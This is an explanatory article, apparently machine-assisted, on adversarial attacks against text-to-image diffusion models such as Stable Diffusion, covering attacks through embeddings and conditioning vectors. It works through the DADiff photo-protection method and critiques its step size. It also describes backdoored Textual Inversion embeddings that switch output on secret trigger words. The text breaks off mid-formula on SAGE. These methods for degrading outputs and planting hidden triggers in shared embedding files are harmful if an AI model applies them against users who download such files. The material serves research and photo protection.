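# Attacking text-to-image diffusion models through their text embeddings

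## How text steers a diffusion model, and which vectors can be attacked

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes some of that noise at each of many steps, guided by the prompt. Stable Diffusion is the best-known open example. Its developers published the weights, the numbers fixed by training, so anyone can run and alter a copy. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report that Stable Diffusion had already produced more than 12 billion images and that most published attacks on such models target it.

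Software converts the prompt into a block of numbers, the conditioning vector, which the image-generating network takes in at every step. Someone with the model's weights can change these numbers directly, using gradients (derivatives that show how a small change to each number raises or lowers some score). With large enough changes, the model stops producing pictures of anything recognisable. Researchers do this to measure how fragile a model is, and as a step in protecting photographs from people who would use them to teach a model somebody's face.

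A text-level attack changes the prompt, the embeddings of its words, or the conditioning vector. An image-level attack changes the pixels of an image used for training or editing. Both kinds usually optimize the same quantity, the network's error in estimating noise.

### Noise, and the error in predicting it

To train a diffusion model, one spoils images with noise and has the network estimate the noise. The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. A noisy image is a weighted mixture:

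$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image and $\epsilon$ is an array of Gaussian random numbers of the same size. The timestep $t$ is an index that sets the noise level. The weight $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of $(1-\beta_s)$ over all steps $s$ up to $t$, where $\beta_s$ is the small noise variance that step $s$ adds.

Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with $\beta$ rising linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule the image enters the mixture at step 500 with a weight of about 0.28 and the noise with about 0.96. At the last step the image's weight is below 0.01 and practically nothing of it is left. The formula jumps straight to any timestep, so a trainer can draw an image, a random $t$ and a random $\epsilon$ and mix them once, without simulating the steps in between. (Software usually numbers the timesteps 0 to 999.)

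The denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image, the timestep and, in a text-to-image model, the conditioning vector $c$. It returns an estimate of the noise. In Stable Diffusion this network is a U-Net, a design that shrinks the image features through a series of layers and then expands them again; other models use a transformer. The denoising error is the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate, averaged over images, timesteps and draws of noise:

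$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,\epsilon}\;\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert_2^2$$

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make $L$ small. Ho and colleagues derived this loss from a statistical bound that gives each timestep its own weight, then dropped these per-timestep weights because doing so improved the images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this reduced the FID score, which measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), from 13.51 to 3.17. Their model did not take text as input. To generate an image, it starts with pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes a portion of it until $t$ reaches its lowest value.

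*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) made two changes that matter for attacks, and Stable Diffusion inherits both. It changed how text enters the model, and it moved the diffusion process from pixels to a smaller array called a latent. A pretrained autoencoder compresses an image into the latent. The diffusion process adds noise to the latent, and a decoder turns the final, clean latent back into an image. The formulas above stay the same with the latent $z$ in place of $x$. An attack on pixels has to backpropagate through the denoising network and then the image encoder, while an attack on the conditioning vector only has to backpropagate through the denoising network.

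### From prompt to conditioning vector

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) describes how a text-to-image model processes a prompt. A tokeniser splits the string into words or pieces of words and replaces each with a token, which is an index in a fixed dictionary. A lookup table maps each token to its token embedding, a list of numbers. The text encoder, a neural network, then converts the whole sequence of embeddings into the conditioning vector.

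The conditioning vector is actually a matrix with one row per token, though the field calls it a vector. In Stable Diffusion v1.5 it always has 77 rows and 768 columns, because the software pads short prompts and cuts long ones. A token embedding is the same in every prompt that contains the token, but a row of the conditioning vector also depends on the surrounding words, because the text encoder mixes information between positions. Stable Diffusion takes its text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

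Gradient methods cannot act on the tokens themselves because tokens are discrete, with nothing halfway between dictionary entries 400 and 401. All quantities from the lookup onwards are continuous, so an optimiser can make small changes to any of them.

The conditioning vector reaches the picture through cross-attention layers, which sit at many depths of the U-Net. The formula of Rombach and colleagues, written with one row per position, is

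$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q=\varphi W_Q,\quad K=cW_K,\quad V=cW_V$$

where $\varphi$ holds the image features, one row for each location in the image, the $W$ matrices are weights fixed in training, and $d$ is the number of columns in $Q$. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores every image location against every token. The softmax turns the scores at each location into positive weights that sum to one. The location then receives the average of the rows of $V$ under those weights. With the prompt "a teapot on a table", locations where the teapot is forming tend to put much of their weight on the row for "teapot".

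$K$ and $V$ are both computed from the conditioning vector $c$, so changing $c$ alters how much each part of the image attends to each token and what it receives from that token. The same $c$ enters every cross-attention layer at every denoising step, so one edit affects the whole generation process.

During generation, Stable Diffusion also applies classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At each step, the sampler estimates the noise with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference by using $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$, where $w$ sets the strength.

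Sizes vary between models, so the counts given below for v1.5 do not apply to SDXL. This later Stable Diffusion model has a second text encoder and a larger cross-attention context, as Podell, English and colleagues (2023) describe in *SDXL*.

### Teaching a model a new subject

Customisation means teaching a trained model a particular person or object from a few images, so that it can place that subject in new scenes. The three common methods all lower the denoising error on those images, but they adjust different numbers to do so.

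*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) adjusts the denoising network itself. It takes three to five photographs of a subject, such as a dog, and captions each one "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token with little meaning of its own. It then continues training the model on these pairs. Adjusting all layers gave the closest likeness in the paper's experiments. This training tends to make the model forget what other dogs look like and repeat the poses in the photographs when it generates the subject. To counter both problems, the method first uses the original model to generate about 1,000 images from the caption "a dog", then adds a term to the training loss that keeps the new model's error low on those images too. About 1,000 iterations are enough, which takes roughly five minutes for Stable Diffusion on one NVIDIA A100 graphics processor.

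LoRA (low-rank adaptation) makes such fine-tuning cheaper. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it for language models, and users of diffusion models adopted it later, often together with DreamBooth. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

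The rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 768 × 768 matrix and $r=4$, the correction has 6,144 trainable parameters, compared with 589,824 for full fine-tuning. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model.

Textual Inversion leaves every weight in the model alone. Gal and colleagues add a made-up word to the dictionary, written $S_*$, and search for the token embedding that lets prompts such as "a photo of $S_*$" reproduce the three to five example images:

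$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,t,\,\epsilon}\; \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(y, v))\rVert_2^2$$

where $y$ is a template sentence and $c(y,v)$ is the conditioning vector that results when $v$ takes the place of the made-up word's embedding. The search starts from the embedding of a plain word such as "cat" and ran for 5,000 steps in their experiments. The likeness is weaker than DreamBooth's. When Ruiz and colleagues asked people which of two outputs on Stable Diffusion looked more like the subject, 68% of answers favoured DreamBooth and 22% Textual Inversion, with the rest undecided. Still, a single embedding captured enough of a particular toy or teapot to redraw it in new scenes, which says a good deal about how much one short list of numbers can do to the output.

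Textual Inversion is the method most similar to an attack. It optimises to lower the error, but if the same optimisation changes $v$ or $c$ to raise the error instead, it steers the model away from any sensible picture.

### Attacks on pixels and their size limit

Image-level attacks came to this field from earlier work on fooling image classifiers, and so did their standard tool, projected gradient descent (PGD). It consists of repeated gradient steps, each followed by clipping the change back into an allowed range. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Make the Most of Everything*, give the version that protects photographs from customisation. They look for a change $\delta$ to the photograph $x_0$ that raises the denoising error, and update it by

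$$\delta^{r+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\omega}\!\left(\delta^{r} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(x_0+\delta^{r})\right)\right)$$

One iteration runs as follows.

1. Add the current change to the photograph, draw a timestep and some noise, and compute the denoising error.
2. Compute the gradient of that error with respect to every colour value of every pixel.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, plus or minus, and move each colour value by the fixed step $\eta$ in that direction.
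4. Clip every entry of the change to the interval from $-\omega$ to $+\omega$.

Although the method is called "descent", the attack moves up the gradient, which is the same procedure with the sign reversed. The limit $\omega$ applies to each colour value separately (an $\ell_\infty$ limit). On the usual colour scale of 0 to 255, a limit of 8 means that no value may end up more than 8 levels from where it began, however many iterations the attack runs. Using only the gradient's sign suits this kind of limit because every value moves by the full step, even where its gradient is small.

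Replacing the photograph with static would stop a model from learning the face, but the owner wants to publish a picture that friends will recognise. The perturbation therefore has to stay faint, and clipping enforces this limit.

A conditioning vector passes from one network to another inside the computer, where nobody sees it, so a large change to it doesn't damage a photograph or attract notice. Tang and colleagues therefore place no bound on the vector when they optimise it to raise the denoising error. They call the result an adversarial prompt vector. Attacks on typed prompts have less freedom, because a moderator or a filter may read the words. Zhang and colleagues criticise most such attacks for adding conspicuous nonsense or rewriting the prompt altogether.

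### Which numbers to optimise

A text-level attack that works with gradients has to settle where along the path from prompt to network it will intervene.

The smallest intervention appends one token to the prompt and optimises only that token's embedding. The attacker controls 768 numbers, but changing them can also change the text encoder's output for other tokens, because the encoder mixes information across positions. Textual Inversion learns the same kind of embedding, so the result fits an existing file format and works in any prompt that includes the token.

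An attacker can also optimise the embeddings at all 77 positions. That makes 59,136 numbers if the start marker, end marker and padding are included, and fewer if the attacker changes only the embeddings of the words the user typed. The embeddings still pass through the text encoder, so the denoising network receives only matrices that the encoder can produce.

Optimising the whole conditioning vector removes that restriction, because the optimiser directly changes the matrix that cross-attention uses. Any matrix reachable through the embeddings is also reachable this way, so the maximum attainable error is in principle at least as large as when optimising the embeddings. The gradient path is also shorter because it skips the text encoder. However, the result may not correspond to any sequence of embeddings, let alone a sentence, and anyone who wants to use it must be able to insert it after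 the text encoder has run.

| What the attack optimises | Count in Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Network between these numbers and the denoising network |
|---|---|---|
| One appended token embedding | 768 | Text encoder |
| All token embeddings | 77 × 768 = 59,136 | Text encoder |
| Conditioning vector | 77 × 768 = 59,136 | None |
| Pixels of a 512 × 512 colour image | 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 | Image encoder |

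The conditioning vector is thus about a thirteenth the size of the image, and one token embedding is 1,024 times smaller than the image. Size is a poor guide to how much an attack can change the output, because each number in the conditioning vector may take any value, while each pixel value may move only a few levels. The network also takes in the altered vector in every cross-attention layer at every step. Attacking a smaller vector doesn't reduce computing time in proportion to its size, because every iteration, on text or on pixels, needs a forward and backward pass through the denoising network, which probably takes up most of the time.

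A perturbation is part of the photograph and remains in every copy of the file, while an altered conditioning vector affects only the generation into which someone inserts it.

### Who can set them

Security researchers distinguish white-box attackers, who know a model's architecture and weights, from black-box attackers, who see only its outputs. Every gradient attack described so far is white-box, which limits who can use these attacks and which models they can attack.

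A tester who has downloaded the weights can change anything, including the tokens, embeddings, conditioning vector, and pixels. The changes affect only the tester's own copy, so the tester learns about the model's weaknesses without harming anyone.

A person protecting photographs also works on a private copy of a model, a surrogate for whatever model an abuser will use. The protector uses the adversarial vector to compute a perturbation for each photograph, and needs to share only the altered version.

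An ordinary user of a web service controls only the prompt. The typed words select entries from the dictionary, and the service's own text encoder does the rest, so the user can't place an arbitrary matrix into cross-attention and can only search for strings that work. Zhang and colleagues describe one attack that appends a word of five random-looking characters, chosen to make CLIP's encoding of the altered prompt differ as much as possible from its encoding of the original. This can change the picture markedly, but the search used Stable Diffusion's text encoder, so it also needed open weights. Another attack they describe uses only the model's outputs and adds typos and look-alike letters to the key words of a prompt.

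Users of Stable Diffusion also share learned embeddings, exchanging Textual Inversion files on public websites. Anyone who downloads one adds a stranger's optimised numbers to the dictionary of a local model, and has no practical way to tell from 768 decimals how they will affect the generated images. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) raises the same worry about whole models, which anyone can publish on open platforms such as Hugging Face.

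### A shared embedding with hidden behaviour

*Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that an embedding file can carry behaviour that its user will not notice in normal use. The aim was to prevent misuse. Suppose someone publishes an embedding of the Eiffel Tower and does not want it used to make fake news pictures of the tower in flames. The publisher picks trigger words, such as "on fire", and trains the embedding so that a prompt containing a trigger produces an unrelated picture, such as a red teapot. This is a backdoor in the usual computer security sense, because an input known to the publisher switches the system to a different output.

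The loss has two parts, both of them ordinary denoising errors:

$$v_* = \arg\min_v \Big[ L\big(\text{tower images},\, c(y, v)\big) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(\text{target images}_i,\, c(y \oplus \text{trigger}_i, v)\big)\Big]$$

where $y \oplus \text{trigger}_i$ is the caption with the $i$-th trigger added and $\lambda$ balances the two aims. Computing every term at every step gets slow. With ten triggers, training would take about 5.5 times as long as normal. So Wu and colleagues instead choose at random, for each training example, whether to show a tower with a clean caption or a target picture with a trigger in the caption, with even odds. Only the embedding changes; the model's weights stay frozen, and the user's copy of the model is the standard one.

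The experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and four subjects, each with one censored phrase. Human inspectors checked images generated from prompts containing the phrase. The forbidden combination was missing from 2% to 23% of the images made with ordinary embeddings, depending on the subject, and from 99% or 100% of those made with backdoored embeddings. Outputs for harmless prompts stayed close to normal. An automatic measure of resemblance to the subject fell by 0.03 to 0.04, from values between 0.64 and 0.80, and agreement with the wording of the prompt barely changed. Word order made little difference, and "fire" alone triggered the backdoor trained on "on fire" in 99.5% of cases.

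One embedding holds only so much. With three triggers and three different target pictures, protection stayed at 99%, but the targets began to merge, and an alarm clock and an elephant statue came out shaped like the teapot. Wu and colleagues put this down to the small size of an embedding and expect that a list of censored words will have to be short. (They give the size as 1,280 numbers, though the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v1.5 uses 768.)

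The scheme does not protect against an abuser who has photographs of the tower, because they can train a clean embedding and ignore the published one. The paper assumes the abuser cannot do this. The scheme is stronger as evidence that shared embedding files can be misused, because a hostile publisher could use the same procedure to attach an offensive picture to a harmless word. The files are also easy to share, since an embedding for Stable Diffusion v1.5 takes about 30 KB, compared with more than 5 GB for a model fine-tuned with DreamBooth.

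Wu and colleagues' embeddings lower the denoising error on a secret pairing of words and pictures as well as the advertised one, and the model still draws good teapots. To stop the model from drawing anything recognisable, an attacker has to raise the error.

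## Optimising the conditioning vector to raise the denoising error

Tang and colleagues compute adversarial prompt vectors in the first stage of DADiff (Dual Anti-Diffusion), the method for protecting photographs that Tang and colleagues proposed in March 2025. The second stage uses the vector to work out faint changes to the photographs. The first stage leaves the photographs as they are and searches for a conditioning vector that makes the model's noise estimates as wrong as possible:

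$$p_{\mathrm{adv}} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,\epsilon}\;\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, p)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $p$ is a complete conditioning vector. Training lowers this same error by changing the weights $\theta$, whereas the attack holds the weights and the photographs $x_0$ fixed and raises it by changing $p$. (The paper pairs timestep $t$ with an image noised to step $t+1$, a difference in indexing that does not affect the method.)

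Since $p$ is unconstrained, the error may have no maximum. The "arg max" means that the search moves toward higher error. It stops after a fixed number of iterations, 500 in the paper's experiments.

### One iteration

The search starts from the text encoder's output for "a photo of sks person", where "sks" is a rare token that serves as [V] in DreamBooth. Each iteration has four steps.

1. Draw a timestep between 0 and 999 and an array of Gaussian noise, and mix the noise into a photograph.
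2. Run the denoising network on the noisy image with the current $p$, and compute the squared difference between its estimate and the true noise.
3. Backpropagate this error to $p$, which gives one derivative for each of its 59,136 entries.
4. Divide the gradient by its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries), multiply by a step size $\eta$, and add the result to $p$.

As a formula, with $L$ for the denoising error and $r$ counting iterations:

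$$p^{\,r+1} = p^{\,r} + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_{p} L(x_0, p^{\,r})}{\lVert \nabla_{p} L(x_0, p^{\,r})\rVert_1}$$

Unlike PGD on pixels, this update involves no clipping and keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries instead of using only their signs. With no limit on any single entry, it is more natural to make the largest changes to the entries that most affect the denoising error.

Tang and colleagues normalise the gradient because its size varies between timesteps, and a few timesteps with large gradients would otherwise account for most of the movement in $p$. Normalising makes every iteration move $p$ by the same total amount, whichever timestep is used.

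The algorithm computes the vector once, on the original model, before any customisation. The second stage repeatedly fine-tunes its copy of the model while altering the photographs, but it does not recompute the vector.

### A worked example with two numbers

The arithmetic is easier to follow on a toy "network" that multiplies a two-number vector $p$ by a fixed matrix:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{estimate} = Ap$$

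Let the starting vector be $p=(1, 0)$ and the true noise $\epsilon=(0.5, 0.5)$. The estimate is $(0.6, 0.4)$, which misses the noise by $(0.1, -0.1)$, so the error is $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$. Its gradient with respect to $p$ is

$$2A^{\top}(Ap-\epsilon) = (0.04,\,-0.04)$$

The error therefore rises if the first number goes up or the second goes down. Dividing the gradient by the sum of its absolute values, 0.08, gives $(0.5, -0.5)$. With $\eta = 0.2$, the new vector is $(1.1, -0.1)$, the estimate becomes $(0.66, 0.42)$, and the error rises to $0.16^2 + 0.08^2 = 0.032$.

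| Steps taken | $p$ | Estimate $Ap$ | Error | Normalised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.020 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| 1 | (1.1, −0.1) | (0.66, 0.42) | 0.032 | (0.8, −0.2) |
| 2 | (1.26, −0.14) | (0.756, 0.476) | 0.066 | (0.97, −0.03) |
| 3 | (1.454, −0.146) | (0.872, 0.552) | 0.141 | |

The absolute values of the raw gradient sum to 0.08 at the first step, 0.16 at the second and about 0.30 at the third, but each step still changes the two numbers by 0.2 in total. The direction also changes. By the third step, almost all the change is in the first number, whereas a sign-based update would still change both equally.

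The error of this linear toy model grows without bound. A real denoising network passes the vector through softmax functions and normalisation layers, which can slow that growth, so its error is not guaranteed to accelerate as steadily.

A small enough step is also guaranteed to raise the error only for the noise drawn in that step. Suppose the next draw is $(0.9, 0.5)$. On that draw, the error is 0.10 with the starting vector and 0.064 with the vector after one step, so the step improved the estimate. (This toy example ignores the noisy image, which would also change.) The attack relies on many draws to average out such reversals.

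Subtracting the normalised gradient from the starting vector, instead of adding it, gives $(0.9, 0.1)$ and lowers the error from 0.02 to 0.016. Further such steps lead towards $(0.833, 0.833)$, where the estimate equals the noise and the error is zero, a natural stopping point that maximising the error lacks.

### Null-text inversion, the editing method behind it

Tang and colleagues took the idea of optimising a prompt vector from an image-editing technique in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models* (Mokady, Hertz and colleagues, 2023). The technique is meant to let users edit a real photograph by changing a word in its caption, such as "doughnut" to "pizza". The model must first reproduce the photograph from some starting noise, and finding that noise is called inversion.

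The method uses DDIM sampling, which generates images without adding fresh randomness between steps. Each step computes the next latent from the current latent and the noise estimate, so one can run the process approximately backwards, from photograph to noise. Every backward step introduces a slight error. These errors matter little without classifier-free guidance, but guidance magnifies them, so the regenerated picture drifts from the photograph.

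Mokady and colleagues correct the drift through the text input. They run the process backwards without guidance and record the latents along the way, $z^*_0$ to $z^*_T$. Then they generate forwards with guidance. At each step they adjust the conditioning vector of the empty prompt, $\varnothing_t$, which the sampler uses for its "without the prompt" estimate:

$$\min_{\varnothing_t}\;\lVert z^*_{t-1} - z_{t-1}(\bar z_t, \varnothing_t, C)\rVert_2^2$$

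$\bar z_t$ is the latent reached so far, and $C$ is the caption's conditioning vector, which stays fixed so that the caption remains editable. Each timestep has its own $\varnothing_t$, initialised with the one found for the previous step.

This objective measures a distance between latents, so it is not quite the denoising error that DADiff raises. *Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) helps to connect the two. Suppose generation has stayed on the recorded path up to step $t$. The recorded latent and the new one then follow from the same point by the same formula, and differ only in the noise estimate put into it:

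$$z^*_{t-1} - z_{t-1} = b_t\,(\epsilon_{\text{recorded}} - \epsilon_{\text{guided}})$$

where $b_t$ depends only on the noise schedule. Bringing the latents together therefore means bringing two noise estimates together. The target, however, is an estimate the network itself made earlier, where DADiff uses the noise that someone actually added. *Negative-prompt Inversion* goes on to show that one can skip the optimisation and put $C$ in place of $\varnothing_t$. The estimates with and without the prompt then coincide, and guidance has no difference left to exaggerate.

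The exact mirror image of DADiff's objective appears elsewhere in the null-text paper, as a weaker method that Mokady and colleagues built for comparison:

$$\min_{C}\;\mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,\epsilon,\,t}\;\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, C)\rVert_2^2$$

Mokady and colleagues test a baseline that optimises the conditioning vector to minimise the denoising error. Maximising the error instead gives the adversarial objective. They call the baseline textual inversion, although it changes the whole conditioning vector rather than a single token embedding. On 100 captioned photographs, it converged much more slowly than null-text inversion, which optimises the empty-prompt vector, and reconstructed the pictures poorly. Mokady and colleagues observe that the baseline is optimised to map every possible noise sample to one image, while null-text inversion follows a single recorded path. Using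 one empty-prompt vector for all timesteps also worked badly. Using a separate vector for each timestep came close to the best reconstruction the autoencoder allows. This took 500 iterations in total, ten per timestep, and about two minutes on an A100.

DADiff uses random noise and a single vector for all timesteps, the two choices that hurt reconstruction, but these probably matter much less for an attack. Reproducing a photograph requires accurate estimates at every timestep and every location in the image, while any large error is enough for an attack. The attack should need about as much compute as null-text inversion, since 500 iterations of either take about the same number of passes through the denoising network.

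### How large is a step?

Tang and colleagues report that ten iterations are enough to stop the model from generating meaningful images, but this is hard to reconcile with the step size they give.

The paper gives a learning rate of $\eta = 0.005$ for "the adversarial examples", a phrase that usually refers to altered images. The rate may also apply to the conditioning vector, since the same sentence covers several rates and the paper gives no other value for the vector. If it does, each step changes the vector's 59,136 entries by 0.005 in total, because the absolute values of an L1-normalised gradient add up to 1. Ten steps change them by at most 0.05 in total, or less than a millionth each on average.

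Spread evenly over the conditioning vector's 59,136 entries, the ten steps would change each entry by less than a millionth, while entries in Stable Diffusion v1.5 are typically around 1 in size. The average change per step would be smaller than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 1, and would usually be lost to rounding in the 16-bit arithmetic that many people use for Stable Diffusion. Even if all ten steps changed the same entry, it would move by only 0.05 and the others would stay the same. Such a change is very unlikely to ruin a picture.

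The normalisation itself suggests one possible solution. In *Anti-Customization Adversarial Examples Against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Multi-Element Collaboration*, a longer, Chinese-language journal version of the work, Ye, Tang and colleagues (2025) say that they borrowed it from MI-FGSM, an attack on image classifiers that accumulates gradients over iterations and was introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017). The public library adversarial-attacks-pytorch implements MI-FGSM by dividing the gradient by the mean of its absolute values rather than by its L1 norm. It then adds a fraction of the accumulated earlier gradients and moves each pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of the sum.

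MI-FGSM gives the same result whether it divides the gradient by its L1 norm or by its mean absolute value. The mean is the L1 norm divided by the number of entries, so switching between them multiplies every gradient by the same constant, which disappears when MI-FGSM takes the sign. DADiff's text stage doesn't take the sign, so the constant, 59,136, directly scales the step. If Tang and colleagues used the mean, each step would move the entries by 0.005 on average, and ten steps could move them by up to 0.05 on average.

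It is also unclear from the printed formula whether the norm covers the whole matrix or each token's row separately, which would make a 77-fold difference.

| Divisor, with $\eta = 0.005$ | Average change per entry, one step | Ten steps, at most | 500 steps, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of the whole matrix (as printed) | 0.000000085 | 0.00000085 | 0.000042 |
| L1 norm of each row | 0.0000065 | 0.000065 | 0.0033 |
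| Mean absolute value of the whole matrix | 0.005 | 0.05 | 2.5 |

The limits for ten and 500 steps assume that an entry always moves in the same direction. Random draws of noise and timestep will undo some of the movement, so the true distances are smaller.

Only the last row looks compatible with the reported pictures. An average shift of 0.05 is about a twentieth of a typical entry, but the gradient determines the direction of every shift, so the effects add up instead of cancelling as random changes would. At 500 steps, the permitted shift is larger than the original values, so little of the prompt may survive.

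Another explanation is that the rate of 0.005 applies only to the photographs, and that the text stage used a much larger rate which the paper omits. The rate fits the photographs' limit of 0.05 per colour value, which ten steps of 0.005 reach exactly. For the printed L1 formula to move the conditioning vector as far as the mean-based version does, $\eta$ would have to be about 296.

Released code would settle the matter, but neither version of the paper links to any. The journal version repeats the same L1 norm and rate. Anyone reproducing the method has to choose a rate by experiment. It also helps to record how far the vector has moved from its starting point, because the number of iterations means little without that distance. One step at a rate of 0.05 can move the vector as far as ten steps at 0.005.

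### From a wrong estimate to a ruined picture

The attack optimises the vector $p$ on noisy versions of existing photographs. Image generation starts from pure noise, so it isn't obvious that $p$ will also degrade generated images.

Part of the answer lies in what the error measures. A noise estimate implies a guess at the clean image, because one can subtract the estimated noise from the noisy image and rescale:

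$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,p)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Putting in the definition of $x_t$ and rearranging gives

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\rVert_2^2 = \frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\lVert \hat x_0 - x_0\rVert_2^2$$

The denoising error on a photograph is thus the squared distance between the photograph and the network's estimate of it, multiplied by a factor that depends on the timestep. This factor is small when the input is very noisy, so a modest error in the predicted noise corresponds to a large error in the estimated photograph. At step 500 of the original 1,000-step schedule, the factor is about 0.085, so one unit of squared error in the noise corresponds to almost twelve units in the estimate.

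Attacks optimised on very noisy inputs also carry over best to ordinary generation. At high noise levels, the network's input during the attack closely resembles the pure noise from which a user's image begins, so if $p$ spoils the estimate there, it should do so for fresh noise too. These noise levels correspond to the early steps of generation, which settle the broad layout of the image. Later steps mostly add detail to it.

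Early errors carry into later steps because the sampler computes each latent from the previous one. A bad estimate moves the next input away from the noisy images the network was trained on, so the network's next estimate may be even worse.

Classifier-free guidance makes the effect stronger. With the settings of Mokady and colleagues, the sampler combines its two estimates as

$$7.5\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C) - 6.5\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

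A guidance scale of 7.5 corresponds to $w = 6.5$ in Ho and Salimans's notation. If an adversarial vector replaces $C$ and shifts the conditional noise estimate by some amount, the combined estimate shifts by 7.5 times as much, and the square of the shift grows about 56-fold. DADiff's objective doesn't include guidance, so a vector can do considerably more harm when images are generated with guidance than its measured error suggests. The same amplification causes the drift in DDIM inversion, where the errors are small and accidental.

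All this makes damage plausible but does not prove it. A more basic difficulty is that the objective measures only how badly a vector fits a particular photograph. A high denoising error can mean that the model cannot generate a coherent image from the vector, or merely that the vector describes something else. For example, pairing a photograph of a woman with the caption "a bowl of soup" should raise the error somewhat, but the model will still generate a good image of a bowl of soup from that caption.

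Unlimited optimisation can probably push the error well beyond what any wrong caption produces, because it can reach matrices that the text encoder cannot output. A simple test would be to measure the errors for several hundred unrelated captions on the same photographs and check whether the adversarial vector's error is far above all of them. Tang and colleagues show the effect of their vectors with generated pictures and do not report the vectors' denoising errors.

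### What the vector is fitted to

The pictures come from a demonstration that starts from the prompt "A photo of a woman". Tang and colleagues generated images with the adversarial vector both from random noise and from noise obtained by inverting an existing image. The random-noise case is more important here because it shows that the damage can extend beyond the noisy photographs used in the optimisation, at least for the examples in the figure.

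The figure compares adversarial vectors with the original prompt, though, and has no control using random changes of the same size. Adding enough random noise to a conditioning vector would presumably also stop it from producing sensible images, so the figure doesn't show how much of the effect comes from following the gradient and how much from leaving the normal range of values. Ye and colleagues do try random and all-zero vectors, but only as substitutes in the second stage, where they evaluate the protected photographs rather than images generated directly from the vectors.

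The expectation in the objective is taken over the photographs being protected, and the experiments use four per person. A vector's effect could depend on something specific to those four pictures, such as a plain background or a particular pose. Tang and colleagues do not test whether a vector computed from one person's photographs raises the error on another's. This may not matter for their purpose, since the second stage applies the vector to the same photographs, but it would matter to anyone hoping to reuse one vector for everybody.

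The optimised vector is also tied to its prompt. It replaces all 77 rows, including those for ordinary words and padding, so an attacker can't append it to a new prompt as they could an embedding learned by Textual Inversion. To attack "a watercolour of a castle", the attacker has to either run a new search from that prompt or assume that a vector that ruins portraits will also ruin images of other subjects. The paper does try other prompts, but on models customised with the protected photographs, so these experiments test the photographs rather than the vector.

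Changing the model raises a similar problem. The main experiments compute the vector on Stable Diffusion v1.5. It might well work in v1.4, which has the same text encoder and dimensions, but it doesn't fit v2.1, where the conditioning vector has 1,024 columns instead of 768. DreamBooth customisation also changes the weights that the search used, so the vector that made the original network's estimates worst need not be the worst for the customised one.

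## Optimising a token embedding against an image classifier

The main alternative to the denoising error as an objective uses an image classifier, a network that gives a probability for each object on a fixed list. This objective requires a finished image, whereas computing the denoising error takes only a noisy photograph and one pass through the network. At every iteration, the attacker generates an image from the current text input, passes it to the classifier, and uses the gradient to change the text input so that the probability of the object in the prompt falls. The attack works if, for example, the prompt asks for a cat and the image contains none.

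Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, built SAGE, an early system of this kind. They ran it on the text-to-image models Stable Diffusion, GLIDE and DeepFloyd. DeepFloyd encodes prompts with T5-XXL, a large language model, instead of CLIP. SAGE can search for a token embedding, a starting noise or, with a language model's help, a readable prompt.

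### The update

The token search uses the prompt "A photo of a [class] [x]", where [class] is an object such as a cat and [x] is one added token. Only the embedding $v$ of that token changes. It starts at zero and moves by

$$v \leftarrow v + r\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{v}\,\mathcal{L}_c(z, v)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_c(z,v) = -\mathcal{D}\big(\mathcal{G}(z,v)\big)$$

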